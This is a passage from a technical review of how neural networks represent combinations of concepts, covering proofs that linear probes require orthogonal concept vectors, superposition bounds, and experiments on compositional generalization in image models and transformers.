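Rescaling to equalize the variance does not solve the problem either. Uselis and colleagues whiten the representation before computing R², but whitening would make the cosine uninformative, so they compute cosines in the original space. If a representation is an exact, noise-free sum over balanced concepts whose subspaces share no direction, whitening makes those subspaces orthogonal whatever their original angle. For example, it turns $(a+b,\ b)$ back into a square grid.

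In the original space, though, a few large coordinates can determine the result. Researchers call representations anisotropic when they spread much further in some directions than in others. Subtracting the overall mean removes a large component that is the same for every image, but not one that varies. Suppose a representation has colour and shape on separate axes, at +1 and −1 as before, and a third coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 that is unrelated to either. With 100 images for each of the four combinations, averaging still leaves around 5 from the third coordinate in each concept vector, so colour becomes something like (1, 0, 5) and shape something like (0, 1, 5) or (0, 1, −5). The absolute cosine is then 25/26, or 0.96, for two concepts whose true cosine is 0.

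The remainder is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so getting it down to 0.1 in this example takes a million images. Synthetic images can reduce the number needed, because every combination can be rendered in the same set of positions, backgrounds and lighting conditions. If the third coordinate depends only on those conditions, it contributes equally to every average, and subtracting the overall mean removes its contribution exactly.

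## Proofs about when concepts must be orthogonal

Stein and colleagues derived orthogonality from random vectors, so their theorem gives no reason to think that learning produces it. A stronger argument would start with something useful that a network does and prove that the network can do it only if its concepts are orthogonal. Uselis and colleagues attempted this in 2026, starting with a probe that learns a concept from some combinations of concepts and then works on all the others.

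### What the theorem assumes

Proposition 1 of the 2026 paper is about a frozen network and $k$ concepts with two values each, where each of the $2^k$ combinations has a single representation. A researcher trains one linear probe per concept on some of the combinations, using gradient descent with the usual logistic loss, and then applies the probes to all $2^k$. The proposition covers two kinds of training set. The first is any $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, one more than half. The second is an anchor combination and the $k$ combinations that differ from it in exactly one concept. With ten concepts, the first kind contains 513 of the 1,024 combinations and the second contains 11. With two concepts, both rules allow any three of the four combinations.

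Uselis and colleagues then impose three requirements. Divisibility means the probes' boundaries give every combination its own region of the space. Transferability means probes trained on any permitted training set classify the whole grid correctly, which implies divisibility. Stability means probes trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

If all three hold, there are vectors $u_{i,0}$ and $u_{i,1}$ for the two values of each concept $i$ such that the representation $z_c$ of every combination $c$ satisfies

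$$z_c=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{i,c_i},\qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\cdot(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0})=0\ \text{ for } i\neq j$$

So R² is 1 and the mean absolute cosine is 0. The theorem puts no condition on the vectors within a concept.

The original four-point grid meets all three requirements. The colour boundary is the vertical line through zero whichever image the researcher leaves out. The tetrahedron, $(a,\ b,\ ab)$, fails transferability because the colour probe trained without the blue circle classifies it as red.

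### The proof in steps

The proof begins with a result from Soudry and colleagues. They showed that when a linear boundary can separate two classes without errors, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the probe towards the maximum-margin separator, the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. This boundary cuts in half, at a right angle, the shortest segment joining a weighted average of one class's points to a weighted average of the other's. If the probe is scaled so that the two ends of the segment score +1 and −1, the training points with exactly these scores are the support vectors.

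Stability then makes every point of the grid a support vector. Take a red image $r$ and the blue image $b$ that matches it in everything but colour. In the training set anchored at $r$, all the images except $b$ are red, because each of them differs from $r$ in some concept other than colour. Since $b$ is the only blue image, it must be one end of the shortest segment, so its score is −1. In the training set anchored at $b$, $r$ is the only red image, so its score is +1. By stability, both sets produce the same probe. The argument works for every such pair, so all red images in the grid score exactly +1 on colour and all blue images exactly −1, regardless of shape.

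The next step shows that changing the colour always moves the representation in the same way. In the set anchored at $r$, the shortest segment runs from $b$ to some weighted average of the red images, $\bar r$. In the set anchored at $b$, it runs from a weighted average of the blue images, $\bar b$, to $r$. Both segments cross the same gap at a right angle to the same boundary, so they are the same vector:

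$$\bar r-b=r-\bar b$$

Suppose $r$ and $b$ are squares. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the red circle in $\bar r$ and $\gamma$ the weight of the blue circle in $\bar b$. The shape probe gives +1 to squares and −1 to circles, so the shape scores of $\bar r$ and $\bar b$ are $1-2\lambda$ and $1-2\gamma$. Comparing the shape scores of the two sides gives $-2\lambda=2\gamma$. Weights cannot be negative, so both are zero. The same reasoning rules out images that differ in size or any other concept, which leaves $\bar r=r$ and $\bar b=b$.

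Turning a blue image red therefore shifts its representation by $2w/\lVert w\rVert^2$ regardless of the image's shape or size, where $w$ is the colour probe's weight vector. Every other concept also has its own constant shift. Adding these shifts to one corner of the grid gives every other corner, which is linear factorization.

The colour score stays the same when the shape changes, so the colour probe's weights are orthogonal to the shape shift. The colour shift is parallel to those weights, so it is also orthogonal to the shape shift.

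Uselis and colleagues write out this argument only for the anchored training sets, but it also works for the larger ones. A set of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations can consist of all the red images and a single blue one, which then has the same role as $b$.

### The converse

Proposition 4 runs in the other direction. Suppose the representation is a sum with orthogonal shifts. Then the vector from any weighted average of blue images to any weighted average of red ones is the colour shift $s_1$ plus some multiple $\Delta_j$ of each other concept's shift $s_j$. Since the shifts are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives

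$$\lVert\bar r-\bar b\rVert^2=\lVert s_1\rVert^2+\sum_{j\neq 1}\Delta_j^2\,\lVert s_j\rVert^2$$

The other concepts can only make the segment longer, so the shortest possible segment is the colour shift itself. This segment joins any red image and blue image that match in everything else. One such pair in the training set is enough to produce the same colour probe as the full grid. An anchored set contains a pair for every concept by construction. The larger sets do too, because the grid splits into $2^{k-1}$ pairs for each concept, and any $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations must include both members of at least one pair.

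For two-valued concepts and maximum-margin probes, then, the three requirements are equivalent to linear factorization with orthogonal concepts.

### Perfect probes without factorization

The earlier examples of perfect probes with a low R² showed that the equivalence does not hold if linear probes only have to classify the full grid correctly. Uselis and colleagues give five such arrangements of two concepts. One arrangement in the plane is regular apart from a few outliers, which lower R² to 0.53. In another, most of the points lie almost on a decision boundary, so a tiny change to an image could alter the prediction. The other three are in three dimensions, where the points have more freedom, and their R² ranges from 0.32 to 0.83.

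Probe accuracy on balanced data measures only this weaker property. The theorem requires probes trained on part of the grid to agree with one another.

### How much depends on exact stability

To see which requirement produces the orthogonality, tilt the four-point grid slightly, so that the network represents an image as $(a+b/4,\ b)$. The colour vector is (1, 0), the shape vector is (0.25, 1), and their cosine is 0.24. The widest-margin colour boundary now depends on which image is missing from training:

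| Missing image | Colour boundary | Is the missing image on the correct side? |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | $z_1=z_2/4$ | Yes |
| Red square | $z_1=z_2/4$ | Yes |
| Red circle | $z_1=0.25$ | Yes |
| Blue square | $z_1=-0.25$ | Yes |

The shape probe also classifies every missing image correctly, so the tilted grid has perfect transfer and fails only stability. For example, the probe trained without blue circles classifies a new image with representation (0.1, 0) as red, while the probe trained without red circles classifies it as blue.

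The tilt can be much larger. Let the colour vectors be $\pm p$ and the shape vectors $\pm q$, with an acute angle between $p$ and $q$. The hard cases for the colour probe are the red circle, $p-q$, and its mirror image, the blue square. If the red circle is missing, the boundary is perpendicular to $p$ and passes through $q$, halfway between the red square and the blue square. The red circle is on the correct side if $p\cdot q<\lVert p\rVert^2/2$. The shape probe has the same condition with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. If the two vectors are equally long, transfer works for every missing combination when the cosine is below 0.5.

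Transfer alone therefore doesn't require orthogonal concepts. Accuracy on held-out combinations measures transfer, not stability, so a network can score perfectly on them even when the cosine similarity between its concept vectors is 0.4.

Uselis and colleagues call exact stability an idealization and leave approximate stability to future work. The tilted grid gives some idea of what to expect, because its colour boundary rotates by 14 degrees between training sets, exactly the angle by which the two concepts depart from perpendicular. At least for two binary concepts that add linearly, a small disagreement between the probes means a small departure from orthogonality, so the theorem's conclusion still approximately holds when its assumption is slightly wrong.

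Defining stability through probabilities also creates a technical problem. On separable data, gradient descent keeps increasing a probe's weights, so the probability of the correct answer approaches 1 for every correctly classified image. If the test compared only these probabilities on the grid's images, the tilted grid would pass after enough training. The proof avoids this by rescaling each probe so that its closest training points score +1 and −1, and by requiring agreement at every point of the space, including points where there may be no images.

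Another assumption is that the network stays fixed while the probes' training set varies. A real network learns its representation from one dataset, with its own gaps, and Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much this matters. The most common use of CLIP involves no probe training, because the vector for a caption such as "a photo of a cat" serves as the weight vector. Uselis and colleagues extend their conclusion to such probes, but the proof fits them poorly. A probe that comes from a caption is stable whatever the image representations are, because it doesn't depend on a set of training images, and it need not be the maximum-margin separator that every step of the proof relies on.

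Finally, the theorem assumes that each combination has a single representation. In a real dataset, different images of red squares have different representations, and the maximum-margin boundary depends on the few images that lie closest to the other class. One badly lit photograph can move the boundary, so it can't be exactly stable across training sets even if the average representations form a perfect grid.

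### When independent vectors are enough

A year earlier, the same three researchers had proved a result that places no condition on the angles between concept vectors (Uselis and colleagues, 2025, Proposition 4.1). It assumes linear factorization and applies to two concepts with $n$ values each. If the concept vectors are linearly independent apart from one unavoidable dependence, a classifier can learn from two combinations per value to classify all the others correctly. With ten digits and ten colours, that means learning from 20 of the 100 combinations.

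The training combinations form a chain. Value 1 of the first concept appears with values 1 and 2 of the second, value 2 appears with values 2 and 3, and so on until the last value links back to the first. Subtracting the representation of a red circle from that of a red square gives the difference between "square" and "circle", and subtracting that of a blue circle from that of a red circle gives the difference between "red" and "blue". Following the chain gives the differences between all the values of each concept. Because each value appears equally often, the average over the training combinations equals the average over the full grid, which determines the centred concept vectors. Adding these vectors predicts the representation of every unseen combination.

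Two steps of the published proof need repair. The first is the claim that the $2n$ equations for the $2n$ unknown vectors have full rank. Their rank is only $2n-1$, for the same reason that the ImageNet-AO data determined only 159 of the 160 vectors. At this point, the proof should also use the condition that the centred vectors of a concept sum to zero.

The other, more important gap is that the proof treats the colour and shape subspaces as orthogonal, which linear independence doesn't guarantee. It does this when it splits each representation into a colour part and a shape part to build the classifiers. For the representation $(a+b,\ b)$, projecting orthogonally onto the colour vector (1, 0) gives $a+b$, which is 0 for both the red circle and the blue square, so the projection doesn't distinguish their colours. The proof works if the projection onto the colour subspace runs parallel to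 the shape subspace instead. In the example, this means subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which leaves $a$. With such oblique projections, the proposition holds at any angle between the concepts.

The two propositions are compatible because they allow different learners. The 2025 classifier first solves for the concept vectors, then removes the other concept's contribution. Every sufficient training set yields the same centred vectors, so the classifiers meet all three requirements of the 2026 theorem, whatever the cosine similarity between the vectors. Uselis and colleagues similarly note in an appendix to their 2026 paper that linear factors are enough in principle to construct suitable classifiers, although gradient descent may not find them.

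So orthogonality is required only for linear probes that maximize the margin. The margin is a Euclidean distance in the network's own coordinates, so rescaling a coordinate changes both the cosines and which boundary has the widest margin. This is one reason some researchers who study language models choose a different inner product before they measure angles.

Uselis and colleagues consider the gradient-descent case the only one of practical interest. This reasonably describes current practice, and when concepts overlap strongly, cancelling one of them does amplify noise. But the 2025 classifier is also practical, since it requires solving only one system of linear equations and has been run on several pretrained models.

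### Subspaces from factored probabilities

Another argument derives separate concepts from probability theory, without a probe or a training algorithm. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) studied systems such as Stable Diffusion, which turn a text prompt into an image. These systems start from noise and repeatedly follow the score, the gradient of the log probability of an image given the prompt. The score gives the change to each pixel that would make the image fit the prompt better.

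Wang and colleagues use the score as the representation of the prompt. Suppose style and content affect separable aspects of an image $y$, so that its probability is a product of a factor for style, a factor for content and a factor for everything else. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_y\log p(y)=\nabla_y\log p_{\text{style}}(y)+\nabla_y\log p_{\text{content}}(y)+\nabla_y\log p_{\text{rest}}(y)$$

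Once we subtract the score of a baseline prompt, changing only the style moves the representation within one subspace, and changing only the content moves it within another. For any given image, a concept with $L$ values needs a subspace of at most $L-1$ dimensions. This is because the score of a prompt that leaves the value open is a weighted average of the scores for the $L$ values, and the differences between $L$ vectors span at most $L-1$ dimensions.

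The crucial assumption is what Wang and colleagues call causal separability, which means that the features one concept produces in the image must not depend on the value of the other. Their counterexample is sex and species. Male deer have antlers and men don't, so no part of the image shows sex independently of species. When they tried to edit sex separately from species, the method failed, as the theory predicts. A red square and a red circle probably satisfy the condition well enough, but many pairs of everyday concepts do not. For example, melting changes the appearance of an apple differently from that of cheese.

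This derivation produces sums but not right angles. If style affected one set of pixels and content another, the two subspaces would be orthogonal. Causal separability also allows the two kinds of features to mix across all the pixels, and the subspaces can then meet at other angles. The editing method nevertheless uses an ordinary perpendicular projection $P$ onto the style subspace. It removes the old prompt's component there and inserts the new prompt's component. If the old prompt has style $s_0$ and content $t_0$ and the new one has $s_1$ and $t_1$, the edited representation is

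$$s_1+t_0+P(t_1-t_0)$$

The last term is content that leaks into the edit. It is zero only if the prompts have the same content or their difference in content is orthogonal to the style subspace.

The edits worked fairly well. Wang and colleagues generated images for 49 unlikely pairs of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting, and asked ten people to rank the results. The raters preferred the subspace edit 48% of the time, and direct prompting and a method that adds scores without projecting 16% of the time each. They rejected all three in the remaining 20%. The leak must have been tolerable in these cases, but the experiment did not measure angles. The score is also different from a hidden layer's activations, so the result is stronger evidence that concepts are additive than that concept vectors have any particular cosine.

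### How many concepts fit

The theorems so far assume that the representation has enough dimensions. Proposition 2 of Uselis and colleagues (2026) shows that a representation needs at least $k$ dimensions for linear probes to classify every combination of $k$ concepts correctly.

The proof counts regions. Three binary concepts have eight combinations. In a plane, each probe's boundary is a straight line. The first line cuts the plane into two regions, and the second line crosses it and makes four. The third line crosses the other two in at most two points, so it passes through at most three regions and cuts each of them in two. That makes seven regions, one fewer than the eight combinations, and at least one combination has nowhere to go. In general, $k$ boundaries in $d$ dimensions create at most

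$$\sum_{r=0}^{d}\binom{k}{r}$$

regions, which is less than $2^k$ whenever $d<k$. For concepts with more than two values, choosing any two values of each leads back to the binary case.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of values per concept, because all of a concept's values can lie along one line. Suppose value $c$ is at position $c$ on the concept's own axis, and the probe for value $j$ has the score $2jc-j^2$. This equals $c^2-(j-c)^2$, so for an input with value $c$, the probe with $j=c$ scores highest. Uselis and colleagues show that if each probe must instead give one fixed score to every match and another to every mismatch, the representation needs at least $1+k(n-1)$ dimensions for $k$ concepts with $n$ values each. For ten concepts with 100 values each, that is 991 dimensions instead of ten.

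The training objective also affects how close a model gets to the minimum. When Uselis and colleagues optimized points and probes together, without an image network, a loss that compares a concept's values with one another usually needed about $k$ dimensions. A loss that trains each value's probe separately against all the others usually needed about $2k$. The difference makes sense geometrically, because a single cut cannot isolate the middle of three points on a line, but a straight cut can isolate any one of them if they lie on a circle.

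Exact orthogonality also limits the number of concepts, because the dimensions of their subspaces cannot add up to more than $d$. If each concept has 60 values whose centred vectors are as independent as possible, each concept takes up 59 dimensions, and a 768-dimensional representation can hold at most 13 of them. If each concept lies along a single line, it can hold 768.

Models probably represent far more concepts than that. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines superposition as a layer with $n$ dimensions linearly representing many more than $n$ features, and it credits *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) with showing that this happens in small networks. Uselis and colleagues describe those networks as two-layer autoencoders, trained to reproduce their input through a narrow layer, that tended to make the features nearly orthogonal.

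A network can use superposition to represent more concepts than it has dimensions because Proposition 2 applies only to probes that are correct for every combination of concepts, and superposition works only if most concepts are absent most of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, illustrates the overlap with five directions in a plane. Suppose they are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart, and that the reading for a feature is the dot product with its direction. If one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the next highest is 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 works. If the first and third features are both present, their readings fall to 0.19 because they point in largely opposite directions, while the absent second feature between them reads 0.62. Other linear probes can't be correct for every combination either, because five lines divide the plane into at most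 16 regions, and five features that can each be present or absent have 32 combinations.

In high dimensions the overlap can be spread thinly. For $m$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $m>d$, the average squared cosine over all pairs is at least

$$\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}$$

This is a version of a bound that Lloyd Welch published in 1974. For 7,680 concepts in 768 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine must be at least 0.034, slightly less than random directions would give. Cosines around 0.03 are therefore compatible with a representation that holds ten times as many concepts as dimensions. Whether this overlap is harmful depends on how many concepts occur together. If overlaps of that size have random signs, 20 other concepts at full strength change the reading for a concept by about 0.15, but 1,000 change it by about 1.1, which is more than the signal itself.

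Linear probes can also miss concepts in superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes features that a linear decoder can recover from features that require a non-linear one. A linear probe would score poorly on the second kind even though the representation contains the information.

If some pairs must overlap, a model can overlap concepts that never occur together, because interference between them is harmless. Correlated concepts interfere with each other often, which favours keeping them apart, but some overlap between them can also be useful. If beaches usually come with sea, a weak reading for "sea" whenever there is a beach is a sensible guess.

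Correlations between inputs make the cosines between concept vectors more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports on small models with three times as many classes as dimensions, from 6 classes in 2 dimensions to 90 in 30. For each setting, the researchers trained ten models, computed the cosines between all pairs of class vectors in each, and measured how well these cosines correlated between models. The correlation was only 0.17 to 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 to 0.47 when inputs were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 to 0.92 when they were correlated globally. In small models like these with uncorrelated inputs, which concepts overlap therefore depends largely on the training run, and a researcher who finds a cosine of 0.3 between two concepts should expect a different value after retraining.

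## Experiments on models trained with known concepts

The proofs establish the geometry that probes need in order to generalize, but not whether ordinary training produces it. To test this, researchers train networks from scratch on data they built themselves, so they know every concept in the data and control which combinations of concepts the network sees.

### Images with some combinations left out

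In their 2025 experiments, Uselis and colleagues gave each dataset two labelled concepts with $n$ values each. The network saw $k$ combinations for every value, so it trained on $nk$ of the $n^2$ combinations, and the researchers tested it on the other $n(n-k)$. The training combinations form a diagonal band that wraps around at the edge of the grid. With three digits, three colours and $k=2$, the grid looks like this:

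| | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Colour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | Seen | Seen | Unseen |
| Digit 2 | Unseen | Seen | Seen |
| Digit 3 | Seen | Unseen | Seen |

Every value is equally common in training. Other properties, such as position or background, vary freely and have no labels.

The network was a ResNet-50 with two linear classifiers, one per concept, on top of a shared representation. It trained for 100 epochs on one of these datasets:

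| Dataset | Images | Labelled concepts | Most values per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Flat heart shapes | Scale, orientation | 6 |
| MPI3D | Photographs of real objects | Shape, colour | 6 |
| Shapes3D | Rendered 3D objects | Scale, hue | 8 |
| Colored-MNIST | Handwritten digits | Digit, colour | 10 |
| FSprites | Abstract outlines | Shape, orientation | 14 |
| PUG | Rendered animals in realistic scenes | Animal, background | 60 |

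(For FSprites, the paper's own list of datasets gives colour as the second concept, but its results and sample images are about orientation.)

Uselis and colleagues measured accuracy on the test set after every epoch and kept the checkpoint with the best score. This would be cheating in an ordinary evaluation, but they did it to give the networks every advantage, so that nobody could blame a failure on stopping training at the wrong moment. The accuracies on unseen combinations are therefore somewhat optimistic, since someone without images of those combinations could not have picked the checkpoint this way.

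### More images or more combinations

With three values per concept and two combinations per value, the networks classified nearly 100% of the seen combinations correctly. On unseen combinations, accuracy fell by only 3% for orientation in FSprites and by 17% for hue in Shapes3D. Accuracy for the other concept in each dataset fell by between 27% and 95%, depending on the dataset.

Accuracy on digits in Colored-MNIST fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. The grid above suggests why. In training, colour 3 never appears with digit 1, so "colour 3 means digit 2 or 3" is a useful rule. The rule is always wrong on the unseen images with colour 3, which all show digit 1.

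Uselis and colleagues then tested whether more images of the same combinations would help. They trained on 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 images of Shapes3D and Colored-MNIST, and on up to 120,000 images of dSprites and FSprites. After a fourfold increase, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on seen ones.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because these runs used $k=1$. Digit 1 always came in colour 1, digit 2 in colour 2 and digit 3 in colour 3, so the digit and colour classifiers were trained on identical labels. If the two classifiers give the same answer for an unseen combination, at most one of them can be right, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 50%. Most of the drop therefore comes from the design, and no number of images could remove it. A repeat on the MPI3D photographs is more informative because it used $k=2$, which makes the labels distinguishable.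 More photographs of the same combinations still did not help.

Training on more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones, even when the total number of images stayed the same. On Colored-MNIST with 60,000 training images, accuracy on unseen combinations was 66.0% when each digit appeared in four of the ten colours and 95.1% when it appeared in eight. A vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, scored 71.0% and 94.5% in the same two settings. FSprites was harder, and the ResNet reached only 80.1% even after seeing 13 of the 14 combinations for each value.

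Accuracy also improved when $n$ grew and $k$ stayed fixed, even though the network then sees a smaller share of the combinations in the grid. This share is therefore an incomplete measure of diversity, but Uselis and colleagues used it to describe how the representations change.

### Probe accuracy saturates first

Uselis and colleagues examined the representations on balanced data for Colored-MNIST, FSprites, Shapes3D and PUG, and they describe three phases:

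| Share of combinations seen in training | Linear probe accuracy | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Chance | Concepts entangled |
| 25% to 75% | 100% | 60% to 80% | R² and orthogonality improving |
| Above 75% | 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8, cosine below 0.1 |

The boundaries are approximate, and the paper reports them inconsistently. Its summary of the same results starts the middle phase at 10% and gives the final cosine as below 0.2 instead of 0.1. These two bounds correspond to angles of at least 78 and 84 degrees, so the concepts end up close to perpendicular either way.

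The evidence for a phase of poor decodability comes from few settings. With 14 values per concept, only $k=1$ puts the share of combinations below 10%, and with eight values even $k=1$ gives 12.5%. When $k=1$ the two labels coincide, so a network can predict both by representing only one concept. Only PUG, with 60 values, allows several combinations per value while keeping the share below 10%.

The probes reach 100% accuracy when the network has seen about a quarter of the combinations, long before the geometry has formed. Probe accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish a network that misclassifies 20% to 40% of unseen combinations from one that misclassifies fewer than 10%. The probes have an advantage because they were trained on every combination, unlike the network's own classifiers.

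R² is the more convincing of the two geometric measures. If a network gave every combination an arbitrary code, R² would be at most 0.22 for grids of these sizes, so values above 0.8 suggest that the representations are close to sums. The cosine would also be near 0 for arbitrary codes, and it would be even lower if the researchers averaged signed values.

However, they computed R² over the whole grid, including the combinations used in training. For a network trained on 90% of the combinations, R² could be high because a sum fits those well, even if it fits the unseen 10% badly. A separate R² for the unseen combinations would show whether the additive structure extends to them.

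Uselis and colleagues varied the diversity of the data and only observed the geometry, so their experiment shows that diversity changes both the geometry and the accuracy, but not that the geometry is responsible for the accuracy. Greater diversity might raise accuracy on unseen combinations solely by making shortcuts less useful. In the three-by-three grid, knowing the colour rules out one digit in three. If each colour appears with nine of ten digits, knowing the colour rules out only one in ten, so a network gains little by using it to guess the digit.

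A direct test would keep the training combinations fixed, change the geometry (for example, by penalizing overlap between concept vectors), and measure whether accuracy on unseen combinations changes. Without such a test, the case that linear factorization helps networks generalize depends on the proofs and the correlation.

### Up to ten concepts

In 2026, Uselis and colleagues went beyond two concepts in runs that optimized vectors and probes together, without an image network. Each combination's vector started out random and was trained for 50,000 steps. The runs covered one to ten concepts, with 2 to 96 values each, in 3 to 32 dimensions. Some runs used unrestricted vectors, and others fixed every vector's length at 1, as CLIP does. For grids with more than 100,000 combinations, the researchers used a random sample of 100,000.

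R² was at least 0.7 in most settings. The mean absolute cosine similarity was lower between concepts than within them, and the between-concept mean fell as the number of concepts grew.

How impressive an R² of 0.7 is depends on the size of the grid. For $k$ binary concepts, arbitrary codes give an average R² of $k/(2^k-1)$, which is 0.67 for two concepts and 0.01 for ten. So with ten concepts, training created nearly all of the additive structure. This may seem surprising, because the vectors can take any values and there are no images in which a red square would resemble a red circle.

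The loss explains much of it. With the softmax cross-entropy loss, gradient descent moves the vector $z_c$ of combination $c$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl(w_{i,c_i}-\sum_{v}p_{i,v}\,w_{i,v}\Bigr)$$

where $w_{i,v}$ is the probe weight vector for value $v$ of concept $i$, and $p_{i,v}$ is the probability that the probe currently assigns to that value. There is one term per concept. Early in training, when the probes assign similar probabilities to all values, the term for colour is the same for every red combination, whatever its shape. Each step therefore adds a sum of one vector per concept to $z_c$. This is only approximately true of the actual runs, because their optimizer, Adam, rescales each coordinate separately.

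A standard loss and a linear classifier can produce additive structure even when the training data include every combination. Uselis and colleagues warn that these runs describe models that already classify the combinations correctly and do not guarantee generalization to new ones. The high R² of the image networks is therefore harder to interpret, since some of it might come from the loss acting on the combinations they trained on.

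The number of dimensions can also partly explain the falling cosine. Two concepts can fit in three dimensions, while ten concepts need at least ten. Random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.5 in three dimensions and 0.26 in ten, so the cosine would tend to fall as dimensions are added to fit more concepts, even without learning.

### Transformers that are never told the concepts

In all of these experiments, the labels told the model what the concepts were. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model separates concepts that nobody has labelled. It used five independent random processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. The researchers merged the five symbols into a single token, which gave $3^3\times4^2=432$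 different tokens, and trained a small transformer to predict the next token. The model saw only each token's number, not the five symbols it stood for.

The transformer has to track each process's hidden state to predict well. The best estimate of one process's state consists of three numbers with a fixed total, so it has two degrees of freedom. The transformer could store the five estimates separately, which takes $5\times2=10$ dimensions, or store one joint estimate covering every combination of states, which takes $3^5-1=242$. Because the processes are independent, multiplying the separate estimates recovers the joint one, so storing them separately loses no information.

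The main transformer in Shai and colleagues' experiments learned separate estimates rather than a joint one. Separate estimates should need 10 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in the transformer's representations, and a joint estimate should need 135. The representations needed about 100 dimensions at the start of training and 11 by the end. This transformer had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint estimate, but Shai and colleagues got similar results with 480.

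The researchers could not measure the overlap between the five concepts by averaging cosines, because the estimates vary continuously and there is no list of concept values. Instead, they varied the symbols of one process while holding those of the other four fixed, and recorded the main directions in which the representation moved. They repeated this for each process and compared the resulting five subspaces in two ways.

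One comparison counts dimensions: if the five subspaces share no directions, their separate dimensions should add up to their joint dimension. At the start of training, the sum was far larger than the joint dimension. After training, the sum was 14 and the joint dimension was 12, so little sharing remained. These counts don't show that the subspaces are perpendicular, since two lines at 30 degrees also span a plane. The other comparison tests this by scoring each pair of subspaces from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (fully overlapping). During training, the score dropped markedly for all ten pairs, but only for the first two directions of each subspace, the two needed for each estimate.

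The separation was already present in the token embeddings, which the transformer looks up before any other computation. After training, these vectors varied in about 12 directions, the number needed to represent the symbols separately, with two directions for each process with three symbols and three for each process with four.

Shai and colleagues also tried data for which separate estimates are not enough. They replaced randomly chosen tokens with random ones. A token that fits what one process was likely to emit is then more likely to be genuine, which makes it better evidence about the other four processes. This links the five estimates, so storing them separately loses information.

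At every noise level tested, the representation still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% of tokens randomized, it stayed close to that size. At higher noise levels it later expanded, which improved the predictions. The early shrinkage supports the researchers' conclusion that transformers are biased towards separate representations. It also means that near-orthogonal subspaces do not prove that the underlying concepts are independent, since a transformer may separate concepts even when that makes its predictions worse.

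Recurrent networks, an older type of sequence model, showed the same tendency less clearly. In another version of the experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each depended on the ones before it, but their states could still be tracked separately once the tokens were known. The transformer separated these processes too.

Unlike the image experiments, these experiments did not include unseen combinations. With independent processes, all 432 combinations of symbols occur in training. The results show that orthogonal subspaces can arise without labels, but not whether such subspaces help with new combinations.

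### Overlap during training

A low overlap at the end of training is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap earlier in training and the overlap expected by chance. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) measured both in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained a transformer with 128-dimensional representations on sequences of six symbols. Each sequence came from a hidden task, which is a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. Three major tasks produced 90% of the sequences, and 1,024 minor tasks produced the rest.

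Such a model can predict the next symbol by recognizing a task it has memorized or by estimating the probabilities from the sequence so far. The second method also works for tasks the model was not trained on. The researchers wanted to know whether the two methods use separate parts of the representation.

For the memorized tasks, the researchers used task vectors, defined in the same way as the concept vectors in the image experiments. The vectors for the three major tasks add up to zero, so they span two dimensions. For new tasks, they searched for the two directions that mattered most to the prediction loss, without restricting where those directions could lie.

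Overlap here is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the two subspaces. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal. For random two-dimensional subspaces in 128 dimensions, the average overlap is 2/128, or 0.016, and 95% of the random subspaces sampled had overlaps between 0.002 and 0.043.

In the middle layers, the overlap in the finished model was within this range, so the two subspaces were no closer to orthogonal than random ones would be. The orthogonality nevertheless developed during training, which the final overlap alone could not show. Between steps 15 and 3,000 of the 30,000 training steps, the overlap at one of these layers was 0.08 to 0.14, five to nine times the chance level, and the largest cosine reached 0.50. The overlap then fell to between 0.014 and 0.026 over the same period in which the model learned to handle new tasks. The directions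 also mattered for performance on new tasks. Removing them increased the loss by up to 0.28 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss), while removing random directions had almost no effect.

Low overlap does not show that a model can handle new tasks. Yan and colleagues repeated the measurement on a model trained with only 64 minor tasks. Its predictions were closer to those of a model that recognizes memorized tasks, but its overlap was also within the range for random subspaces.

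The same study suggests that a probe may locate a concept in directions other than those that affect the loss. The researchers searched for the directions that affect the loss and also used linear regression to find where the representation encodes the statistics of a new sequence. In the third of the six layers, the subspace found by regression contained almost all of the task subspace, with an overlap of 0.995, while the directions that affected the loss had an overlap of 0.004 with it.

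The two results differ so much because the model also represents how closely a new task resembles the major ones. That resemblance depends on the statistics of the sequence, so regression detects it, even though it matters little for predicting new tasks. Someone who relied on regression would conclude that the two methods of prediction share a subspace, but the directions that matter for new tasks are almost perpendicular to it.

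### Diversity and the amount of data per combination

When the total amount of data is fixed, adding tasks leaves less data for each one. Yan and colleagues separated these two effects. When the minor tasks together always made up 10% of the data, the model switched from recognizing memorized tasks to estimating probabilities from the sequence at around 150 minor tasks. When they kept the data per minor task constant, the model continued to rely on memorized tasks at every number they tested up to 256. They conclude that the model switched because each task had less data, not because there were more tasks. Larger models, which can memorize more, switched at higher numbers of tasks. Increasing the width from 32 to 512 dimensions moved the switch from about 32 minor tasks to almost 400.

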